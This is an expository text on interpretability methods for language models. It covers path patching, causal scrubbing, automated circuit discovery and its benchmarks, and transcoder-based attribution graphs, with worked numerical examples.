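For interpretability, it matters whether the weights depend on the text. Zhu and colleagues tested a static version, with weights fixed after training, and a dynamic version that adjusts them for each token. In a model with about a billion parameters and four streams, the loss was 2.811 with ordinary skip connections, 2.791 with the static version and 2.781 with the dynamic one. The static version achieved about two-thirds of the dynamic version's improvement, and an analyst could compute its skip factors from the weights alone.

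## Testing a set of paths by intervention

Every term in a path expansion is an exact part of a sum, but the model's prediction may not depend on it. Another term may cancel it, as in the earlier example of a head that deletes information, or it may raise all the logits equally and leave the prediction unchanged. *Path patching* tests whether the model uses particular paths by running it on one text while sending signals from another text along those paths. If the paths matter, the output should change. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced the technique for attention heads, and *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) extended it to any set of paths.

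### A separate copy for each path

In the ordinary component graph, all of a component's readers share its one output, so replacing that output tests every path through the component at once. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore redraw the computation as a *treeified graph*. They copy every component that has several readers, together with everything that feeds into it, until each copy has a single reader. The input then appears once for each path.

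Their example has two layers, f_0 and f_1, each of which adds its output to what it reads:

G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x.

The input x occurs four times. Giving each occurrence its own label produces the treeified version:

G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.

Here x_0 belongs to the direct path, x_1 to the path through f_0 alone, x_2 to the path through f_1 alone, and x_3 to the path through both. If all four are equal, the result is the same as before. To test the path through both layers, an experimenter changes only x_3.

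This construction does not require the layers to be linear. If f_1 is an MLP layer, the experimenter runs the whole layer on the sum of a signal from one text and a signal from the other, and observes its output. The experimenter does not have to divide this output between x_2 and x_3, but the result now depends on what the other paths carry.

### The procedure and a worked example

A path-patching experiment has four steps:

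1. Choose an input on which the model shows the behaviour, and a contrasting input that differs in the property under study.
2. Run the model on both and record the output of every component.
3. Run the model on the original input again, but send the contrasting signal along the chosen paths. Each component on a path recomputes its output from this mixed input, and only the next component on the path receives the new output.
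4. Measure the change in the model's output, and average it over many pairs of inputs.

The experimenter can patch the paths that seem important and look for a large change, or patch all the others and look for a small one.

Consider a one-token text and a residual stream of one number. The embedding is e, and a head writes 2e. An MLP layer then reads the total, s, and writes −ReLU(s − 4), which lowers the stream when s exceeds 4. Suppose e is 2 for the original text and 0 for the contrasting one. On the original text, the head writes 4, the MLP layer reads 6 and writes −2, and the output is 2 + 4 − 2 = 4. On the contrasting text, every value is 0.

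| What carries the contrasting signal | MLP layer reads | MLP layer writes | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | −2 | 4 | |
| The head's whole output | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Head → output | 6 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| Head → MLP layer → output | 2 | 0 | 6 | +2 |
| Embedding → MLP layer → output | 4 | 0 | 6 | +2 |
| Both paths into the MLP layer | 0 | 0 | 6 | +2 |

Patching the whole head suggests that it adds 2 to the output. Patching its paths separately shows that it adds 4 directly and removes 2 through the MLP layer. If it removed 4 through the MLP layer, patching the whole head would change nothing, and the head would look irrelevant.

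The last three rows show a limit of the method. Patching either path into the MLP layer raises the output by 2, but patching both still raises it by only 2, because either change alone silences the layer. A path's measured effect therefore depends on which other paths the experimenter has already patched.

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) discusses two ways to summarise these varying effects. The *Shapley value* averages a path's effect over the possible combinations of other patched paths, which in the example gives each of the two paths a contribution of −1. The paper's own measure moves the input gradually from a baseline to its actual value and adds up the gradient along each path. In the example, the MLP layer is active only for the last third of this change, so the embedding's path gets −0.67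 and the head's gets −1.33. With either measure, the contributions add up to the correct total of −2. The two measures agree on the paper's toy network, but this example shows that they can differ.

They applied their measure to image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, but not to language models. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, they examined a neuron that was very active on images of the digit 3 but contributed little to the correct logit. The 16,384 paths from the neuron to that logit carried large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled.

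### The circuit for indirect object identification

In the study that introduced path patching, which is still its best-known use, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small picks "Mary" over the repeated name "John" in the indirect object identification task. For the contrasting text, they used the same sentence pattern with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. They measured the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one, which averaged 3.56 in the intact model.

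To test a connection between two heads, they replaced the sending head's output with its output on the contrasting sentence and froze all other heads at their outputs on the original sentence. They recomputed the MLP layers in between and recorded the resulting input to the receiving head. In a final run, they gave the receiving head this input and recomputed everything after it normally. A "direct" connection in this study can therefore pass through MLP layers, and each experiment covers every path from the receiving head to the output.

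The analysis worked backwards from the logits. Three mover heads directly raised the logit difference, and two "negative" heads lowered it. Patching connections into the mover heads' queries led to four inhibition heads (Q-composition). Patching the inhibition heads' values led to two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads (V-composition), and patching the induction heads' keys led to two previous-token heads (K-composition).

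Other contrasting texts helped to identify what the inhibition heads write. Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with those from sentences in which they had changed the names, the order of the names, or both. The resulting logit difference was approximately

2.31 · (position signal) + 0.99 · (name signal),

where a signal is 1 if it matches the original sentence and −1 if it points to the other name. The name signal is 0 if the names are unrelated. Information about where the repeated name first occurred therefore matters more than twice as much as information about which name it is.

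The final circuit has 26 heads. It kept 87% of the logit difference when the researchers replaced the outputs of all other heads with their averages over the contrasting sentences. But removing all three mover heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated. A small effect from removing a component is therefore weak evidence that the intact model does not use it.

To look for missing components, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared the results. Random selections of heads gave similar results in both, but a targeted search found selections for which the two differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete. A simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads came closer to the full model's logit difference but matched the model less closely when random heads were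 removed from both, so comparing performance alone would have favoured the less complete circuit.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) checks for compensation more directly by first removing the possible substitutes and then testing whether an apparently weak component has become necessary.

If the model finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, as the circuit implies, then repeating the other name as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence that repeated the other name raised the rate at which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one from 0.7% to 23%. Adding a sentence that mentioned the already repeated name again had no such effect.

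Wang and colleagues did not analyse the MLP layers, but path patching can also trace paths through them. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) studied prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model should complete with a number above 17. Patching direct connections to the logits identified MLP layers 8 to 11 and one attention head as important. MLP layer 10 depended mostly on MLP layers 8 and 9, and MLP layer 8 depended on attention heads that pick out the starting year. The researchers traced these dependencies without expanding any MLP layer into separate terms.

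### How much of induction the expected paths explain

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured how well a proposed set of paths accounts for a behaviour. They send the contrasting signal along every path outside the set and calculate the average size of the resulting error. They then compare it with the error when no path counts as important:

proportion explained = 1 − (error with the proposed paths kept) / (error with no paths kept).

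This method was applied to an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads, trained on web text. Two second-layer heads looked like induction heads. When all paths through these two heads carried signals from a random text, the loss on each token changed by 0.702 on average. This was the error with no paths kept.

The standard explanation says that the heads form their values and queries from token embeddings and their keys from a previous-token head. The researchers tested each claim separately and then all three together. They also tested a broader version, in which any first-layer head could pass on the relevant token:

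| Input to the induction heads | Standard explanation | Broader version |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Queries | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Keys | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three | 28.2% | 48.6% |

Allowing queries and keys to use the last few tokens raised the overall figure to 55.2%. To find what was missing, the researchers looked at which tokens the patched model predicted worse than the original did. Many were names that had already appeared, and one of the two heads seemed to make such words more likely to recur, whatever came before them. Including the paths for this second behaviour raised the figure to 73.5%.

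*Causal scrubbing*, from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, is a more general method than path patching. A hypothesis specifies which activations an experimenter can replace with those from other inputs without changing the behaviour, and the experimenter tests it by making those replacements. Path patching is the special case in which the hypothesis is only about which paths matter.

*causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports a test on a model with the same architecture, using tokens for which induction was likely to help. Replacing the two induction heads' outputs raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The researchers scored each hypothesis by how much of this 0.053 increase it removed. The standard explanation scored 90% for values, 51% for queries and 79% for keys, but only 35% for all three together. They then refined it:

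| What the hypothesis allows | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 35% |
| All first-layer heads, with attention patterns from another text | 62% |
| The last three tokens in queries and keys | 76% |
| Previous-token head and three others left intact in queries and keys | 91% |
| Those three treated as attending only to the present token, in queries only | 86% |

The last row scores lower than the one above it, but the researchers valued it because it represents a more specific claim. The three heads often attend to other copies of the current token. In the first layer, this has the same effect as attending to the current token itself, because all the copies have the same embedding.

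These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who compared losses token by token. The causal scrubbing experiment compared average losses, so a loss that was 0.1 too high on one token could cancel one that was 0.1 too low on another. In both experiments, though, the standard paths alone accounted for only about a third of the two heads' effect, and much of the remainder depended on other first-layer heads.

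A high score shows that a set of paths is sufficient to produce the behaviour, but the set may still be incomplete. For example, if five heads all push the output toward the same answer and any three are enough to produce it, a set containing only three of them gets a perfect score while leaving out the other two.

### What the contrasting signal should be

The result also depends on what replaces the original signal. Zeros and averages are easy to use, but later components may never receive them in normal operation. A signal from another text is more realistic, and the choice of text determines what the experiment tests.

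Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues demonstrated this with GPT-2 small and the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number. The model tends to continue with a somewhat larger number. When the researchers added random noise to the input of head 5.6, the probability that a number came next fell from 88.1% to 82.5%. When they gave the head the signal for a different number instead, the probability was 88.0%. They suggest that the head helps the model recognise that N is a number, whichever number it is, and that noise disrupts this while another number does not. By substituting other numbers instead of adding noise, they could exclude such heads and look for those that use the value of N. Keeping only two of the 144 heads explained 72.8% of the behaviour, and keeping eight explained 98.0%.

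Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the same contrasting text for all the paths they replace, because mixing realistic signals from different texts can produce an unrealistic result. For example, if three components compute the same quantity and a later one averages them, using a different text for each may give an average that no real text would produce. Using the same text also means that paths whose effects cancel can count as unimportant when patched together, although each would seem important if patched alone. It also saves computation, because paths that carry the same signal can share its calculation.

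### Automated searches score edges

Path patching by hand requires a researcher to choose what to test next. Testing every path is impractical because GPT-2 small has about 10^17 paths through its heads and MLP layers, even without separating queries, keys and values. Automated methods usually score the edges of the model's component graph instead, because there are only about 32,000 of them.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search. It works backwards from the output, replacing the signal on one edge at a time with the signal from a contrasting input. If the replacement changes the output distribution by less than a chosen threshold, the algorithm removes the edge permanently. On the greater-than task, it kept 68 edges, all of which the earlier manual study had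 also found. However, the results were very sensitive to the choice of replacement signal. On two small models with known algorithms, ACDC performed poorly with contrasting inputs but found the circuits perfectly with zeros.

Each test requires another run of the model. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced, estimates the effects of all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. Its score for an edge is

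(contrasting signal − original signal) · (gradient of the output measure with respect to the signal).

This is a straight-line approximation. In the worked example, the replacement changes the head's signal to the MLP layer by −4, and the gradient at the original input is −1, so the estimated effect is their product, +4. The true effect is +2, because the layer stops responding halfway through the change. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs, which lowers the estimate in the example to about +1.3.

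Syed and colleagues found only a weak match between EAP scores and exact patching effects on a task of completing Python documentation (R² = 0.27). EAP still recovered the manually found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. A rough ranking can be enough to separate important edges from unimportant ones. The comparison with ACDC assumes that the manual circuits are correct.

Scoring edges also loses information about paths. Suppose one path runs from head a through an MLP layer to head b, and another from head c through the same layer to head d. A circuit that keeps these four edges also contains the paths from a to d and from c to b, even if the model doesn't use them. An edge can get a low score because the effects of the paths through it cancel. *APP* (2025) warns that automated circuits can be noisy and can omit components that work against the correct answer.

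*IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) scores whole paths from input to output. The method passes the change in one component's output only to the next component on the path, as in the treeified graph. It builds paths backwards from the logits and extends only those whose effect so far exceeds a threshold. This assumes that a complete path has no larger effect than the partial path it extends, which can fail when the effects of several continuations cancel. On the indirect object task, the method found 97.5% of the components in the 2022 circuit but only 47.6% of its edges.

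### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a benchmark for comparing these methods on four tasks and four language models. For each circuit, they calculate

f = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit),

where each term is the logit difference between the correct answer and the answer to the contrasting input. If the full model scores 4, the empty circuit −2 and the tested circuit 2.5, then f is 4.5/6, or 0.75. They measure f for circuits of many sizes and report two summaries. CPR is the average of f, so higher is better, and CMD is the average distance between f and 1, so lower is better.

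Subsequent submissions came through a shared task, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe. For indirect object identification, their results include:

| Method | GPT-2 small, CMD | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CMD | GPT-2 small, CPR | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
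| EAP-IG (inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Ensemble of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | 2.43 | 1.88 |
| Improved edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 | 1.71 |
| Path scoring (IPE) | 0.02 | 0.57 | 2.24 | 0.35 |

A CPR above 1 means that the circuits favor the correct answer more strongly than the full model does, typically because they leave out components that suppress it. Such circuits may perform well but explain the model poorly, so CMD is the better measure of explanation.

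EAP-IG did best on average in the original benchmark. Exact edge patching did not always beat it, even though it measures each edge's effect without approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples because the method is slow, and that the effects of single edges do not reliably predict the effect of removing many together. In the shared task, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, 2025) improved how edges are selected after scoring, for instance by filtering out edges whose scores changed sign between samples. Path scoring was among the best methods on GPT-2 small but did poorly on Qwen-2.5, which has more layers and therefore far more paths. Brunello and colleagues think their search found too few paths.

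New search methods continue to appear. *MechRL* (2026), for example, uses reinforcement learning to train a single policy that removes edges from GPT-2 small for twelve behaviours. But several 2026 studies question the scores researchers use to choose between circuits. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, reports several checks instead of one number because changing the replacement signal can reverse the ranking of methods.

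Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They tested whether the circuit whose output distribution was closer to the full model's also gave the full model's answer more often on new prompts. For circuits found by four automated methods, ranking by distribution put the worse circuit first in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. They attribute such errors partly to the replaced signals outside a circuit, which change the inputs to the components inside it. In 100 selected cases, restoring some of the original signals reversed the wrong ranking 96 times.

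Those cases were chosen because the error persisted, so they do not show how often replaced signals cause the error. The test on new prompts also ran the circuits with replaced signals, but it counted only the top answers, whereas the first score compared whole distributions. That difference in scoring alone should produce some disagreement. The choice of replacement clearly matters, however. Among modified versions of the greater-than circuit, the error rate was 4.4% when the replacement signals came from other prompts and 53.4% when they were zeros.

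Even a reliable score may not single out one circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on five Pythia models and extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different edges, but edges found for only one frequency group also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with equally common tokens also produced different circuits. The algorithm seems to select one of many interchangeable sets of edges, so finding two different circuits is not evidence of two mechanisms. The same tests did detect a difference in small models that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules.

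They also found that evaluating components instead of edges can greatly exaggerate a circuit's accuracy. It is common to keep all of a component's outgoing edges if the search selected at least one of them. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges, because the circuit then included many edges that the search had rejected.

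## Path sums between features for one prompt

The circuits in the previous section consist of attention heads and whole MLP layers, each of which takes part in many unrelated behaviours. Neurons are smaller units, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning each responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across many neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) instead traces paths between *features*, which are learned units that ideally stand for one concept each. For a single prompt, its method produces an *attribution graph*, in which every edge is a sum over paths.

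### Features from transcoders

A transcoder is a wide, sparse layer that researchers train to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the same input. Feature i reads the residual stream along an encoder direction e_i and writes along a decoder direction d_i:

a_i = JumpReLU(e_i · x), output = Σ_i a_i d_i.

JumpReLU replaces values below a threshold with zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. A training penalty keeps most features at zero on each token. An active feature has a linear input and a linear output, so virtual weights can connect it to other features.

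Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also produce features, but they reconstruct a vector of activations rather than a layer's computation. Connecting an SAE feature before an MLP layer to one after it therefore still requires going through the layer's nonlinear neurons. A transcoder replaces those neurons with its own features.

Ameisen and colleagues use *cross-layer* transcoders. Each feature reads its input at one layer but has a separate decoder direction for the MLP output of that layer and each later one. If a model amplifies the same concept layer after layer, one feature can therefore represent the whole sequence of amplifications. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph with an ordinary transcoder for each layer had a path of length seven that contained only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced this path to features in the first layer.

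They trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. In the largest transcoders, an average of 88 features were active per token for the research model and 235 for Haiku. When features replaced all the MLP layers of the research model, its top prediction stayed the same on about half of the test prompts.

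### A replacement that is exact on one prompt

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a *local replacement model*. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scales, and at each layer and position they add an error term, which is the real MLP output minus the transcoders' reconstruction. If the MLP output is (3, 1) and the reconstruction is (2.6, 1.2), the error term is (0.4, −0.2).

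The local model now gives exactly the same logits as the original. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the error terms add back whatever the transcoders miss, so the logits would match even if the features were useless. The match also holds only for the original input. If an experimenter changes an early feature, the later features change but the error terms stay constant, and the real MLP layers may respond differently from the local model.

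### Each edge is a sum over routes

The nodes of the graph are token embeddings, active features, error terms and the logits of likely next tokens. A feature that is active at two positions counts as two nodes. The edge from feature s to feature t is

edge(s → t) = a_s · w(s → t), with w(s → t) = Σ_p e_t · (π_p d_s).

Here p runs over every route from s to t that passes through attention heads and the residual stream but no other feature. The sum is the path expansion of an attention-only model, applied between two features instead of between a token and a logit. The matrix π_p combines the attention weights, OV matrices and frozen normalisation scales along the route. If s is a cross-layer feature, the sum includes all the layers s writes to before t reads.

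Suppose a source feature has activation 2 and writes along (1, 0), and a target feature at position 2 reads along (2, 2). A single head lies between them, with W_OV = [[0, 0], [1, 0]]. Position 2 attends to position 1 with weight 0.75 and to itself with weight 0.25. W_OV maps (1, 0) to (0, 1), whose dot product with (2, 2) is 2.

| Position of the source | Along the stream | Through the head | Edge |
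|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 2 × 0.75 × 2 = 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 0.25 × 2 = 1 | 5 |

The edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation function, apart from any constant bias. Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an analyst cannot trace the computation back past them.

One backward pass from the target, with gradients blocked at every nonlinearity, gives the edges from all sources without listing the routes. An earlier algorithm in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) searched path by path. It extended each path by one step, kept only the paths with the highest attributions, and finally merged them into a graph.

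Restricting the graph to active features leaves out interference weights between features that never occur together, but it also hides inhibition. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, so they are inactive on a question about Michael Jordan and the graph does not show them by default. Comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" revealed them.

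### Total influence as a matrix series

A feature can also affect a logit through other features. Let M be a matrix whose entry M_ts is the direct influence of node s on node t. Then (M²)_ts adds up the influence over all routes of two edges, M³ does the same for three edges, and the total is M + M² + M³ + …. In an acyclic graph with n nodes, no route has more than n − 1 edges, so M^n = 0 and the series ends. Since

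(I − M)(I + M + … + M^(n−1)) = I − M^n = I,

the total influence is (I − M)^(-1) − I.

Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and then divide it by the sum of all edges into the same target. Here is a graph with four nodes, a token, features f and g, and a logit:

| Target | Original edges | Normalised influences |
|---|---|---|
| f | token 4 | token 1 |
| g | token 3, f −1 | token 0.75, f 0.25 |
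| Logit | token 1, f 3, g 6 | token 0.1, f 0.3, g 0.6 |

The influences on the logit are:

| Source | One edge (M) | Two edges (M²) | Three edges (M³) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 0.10 | 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.75 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| f | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.45 |
| g | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

One two-edge route from the token goes through f (1 × 0.3), and the other goes through g (0.75 × 0.6). The only three-edge route goes through f and then g (1 × 0.25 × 0.6).

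Because the method drops the signs, these totals measure how much a node is involved, not its net effect. In the example, f adds 3 to the logit directly, but it also reduces the input of g from 3 to 2, which reduces g's contribution from 9 to 6. Removing f would therefore leave the logit unchanged, although its influence is 0.45.

### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The pruning algorithm sorts the nodes by their influence on the logits, weighting each logit by its token's probability. By default, it keeps the top nodes as long as their combined influence is at most 80% of the total. In the example, the token and g account for 1.60 of 2.05, or 78%. Adding f would exceed 80%, so the algorithm drops f.

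It then normalises the remaining edges again and scores each by multiplying it by the influence of its target node. It keeps the highest-scoring edges that together account for about 98% of the total score. Pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500.

For long prompts, even building the full graph takes a lot of computation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) therefore includes only the 7,500 most influential features. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes graphs for whole conversations, with features that summarise a turn instead of a single token.

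### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Haiku in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". They grouped features with similar roles by hand and found two main chains. In one, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which activate "say Austin" features. In the other, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which also promote "say Austin". The graph also contained evidence of a shortcut alongside this two-step reasoning.

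The researchers tested the graph on the original model by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal activations, rather than patching in signals from another text. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but barely changed "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model produce words that were not capitals.

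They also ran the prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" and identified the corresponding "California" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones in the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This swap is strong evidence for the intermediate step because it produced the specific answer that the graph predicted. Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, but some needed stronger activations.

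Some effects in such experiments don't test the graph, because the researchers held the MLP outputs at their modified values up to a chosen layer, and within that range the direct effects on other features must agree with the graph. They therefore gave most weight to changes in the model's output. They typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, and they often had to push features well below zero, so the results support the direction of an effect more than its size.

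Grouping features takes a lot of work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates it with language models, but tests only one model and a limited set of tasks. Its grouping method does not use the features' layers, their positions or the edges between them, all of which human analysts can use.

### How complete and faithful the graphs are

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* defines the *replacement score* as the share of influence on the logits that travels all the way from token embeddings through features. It defines the *completeness score* as the share of each node's input that comes from features or embeddings, averaged over nodes and weighted by their influence.

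In the four-node example, suppose an error term supplies half of the input to g, measured after normalisation. The error term's influence on the logit is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the replacement score is 0.7. The completeness score is about 0.85, because it counts the inputs to f and the logit fully and the inputs to g by half.

For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", cross-layer transcoders gave a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. Per-layer transcoders gave 0.37 and 0.78. Pruning lowers the scores, since removed nodes count as errors. The effect was as follows for a prompt that asks for an invented acronym:

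| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A complete graph can still describe the wrong mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by deleting features one at a time on 20 prompts and measuring the change in later features. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph was 0.72. They also compared how the local replacement model and the original model responded to the same changes. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the error grew substantially over further layers, especially in the size of the response. They suspect that the frozen normalisation scales partly cause this error.

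Lindsey and colleagues report that they gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from these successes. On other prompts, error terms can hide everything of interest. When a prompt used scrambled spelling to ask for malicious software, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what had led the model to refuse.

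The property that makes cross-layer transcoders' graphs short also gives them a further weakness. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) tests them on a small Boolean model whose true circuit is known. The transcoder could rewrite a circuit of several steps as a sum of one-step circuits with the same output. In the Dallas example, this would mean a graph that goes straight from "Dallas" to "say Austin" when the model passes through "Texas". The reverse error, showing an intermediate step that the model doesn't use, is less of a concern in that example because the swap with California tested the step in the model itself.

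### Do the graphs need transcoders?

Two papers from 2026 question whether neurons are poor units for building circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) built circuits directly from the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. On a test of subject–verb agreement, about 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form, and replacing only those neurons' activations with averages removed nearly all of it. The neuron circuit was about as small as the circuits built from SAE features.

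These results differ from earlier ones partly because Arora and colleagues treated the activations between an MLP layer's two matrices as the neurons. Earlier comparisons had often used the coordinates of the layer's output, which needed circuits about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues also scored neurons by their effect on the model's output, whereas Ameisen and colleagues had selected them only by how active they were.

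They then repeated the Dallas test in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their method selected 257 neurons, and they picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups similar to those in Haiku, and changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. On most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

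*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many transcoder features are nearly copies of individual neurons, with reading and writing directions that closely match the neuron's. Across 13 openly available transcoders, these "neuron features" made up roughly half of the active features in late layers but a much smaller share in early layers.

To check which features match the real layer's response to small changes, they also compared the transcoder's matrix of first derivatives with the MLP layer's in Gemma 3 4B. The cosine similarity was about 0.3 with all features and about the same with neuron features alone, but only 0.05 with the others alone. The other features were also less stable. Two transcoders with a million features each, trained from different random starting points, shared only about 22,000 features, and nearly half of these were neuron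 features.

Transcoders still represent some specific concepts that neurons do not. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the top text for the best neuron almost never did. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such concepts. Their results make neurons a reasonable starting point for graphs of late layers, but Shabalin and Piotrowski examined individual neurons mainly at high activations. At lower activations, neurons were harder to interpret than transcoder features.

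The graph method works with other units and other kinds of network. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma 3 4B with images as well as text, and *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts it to image generators. In one of these generators, editing features chosen from the graph corrected a habitual colour more often than editing features chosen because they were active together, but it still destroyed a third of the objects.

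### What moved, but not why

Like any expansion with frozen attention, attribution graphs do not explain why attention heads attend where they do. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but does not show that "Sally" was the right token to copy because it followed "Aunt". The 2021 analysis of induction heads did explain this step, so Ameisen and colleagues consider the new graphs a regression in this respect.

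For the same reason, the graph for a multiple-choice question shows that the answer "B" came from the token "B" in the question, but not how the model identified B as the correct answer.

### Splitting attention scores into feature pairs

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill this gap by expanding the attention scores too. An SAE writes the stream at the query position as a sum of features a_i v_i, and the stream at the key position as a sum b_j u_j, plus a bias and an error on each side. A head's score then contains the terms

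Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (v_i^T W_QK u_j).

This expansion of attention scores has one term for each pair of features, whereas the earlier one had one for each pair of paths. With 100 active features on each side, there are 10,000 terms, so the researchers sort them by size and examine the largest.

Their example "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" shows what the pairs can reveal. The model must attend to "Sue". With invented numbers, the main terms in the score look like this:

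| Query feature | Key: follows "Mary" | Key: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 3 | 0.2 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0.1 | 2 |

The large entries are on the diagonal, as Kamath and colleagues found in Haiku. Two separate terms raise the head's attention score for "Sue". One is there because "Sue" follows an earlier "Mary", as in the standard induction mechanism, and the other because "Sue" is the name of an aunt or uncle. The real scores contained several further terms, including one that raised the scores of names in general.

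To find which heads matter for an edge, the researchers also split the edge by head. In a transcoder graph, this quickly becomes impractical. If ten layers of 12 heads lie between two features, there are 13^10, or about 140 billion, sequences of heads that could connect them. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by using SAE features at every layer as intermediate stops. Each edge then spans one layer, and head h contributes

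a_s a_t (v_t^T W_OV^h v_s) · A^h_ts,

where A^h_ts is the head's attention from the target's position to the source's. The cost is that the edges now have to cross the original MLP layers, where attributions are no longer linear and may hold only for the given prompt.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, they selected the heads that contributed most and suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in those heads' key computations. The model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to change roughly 3–10% of all heads because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

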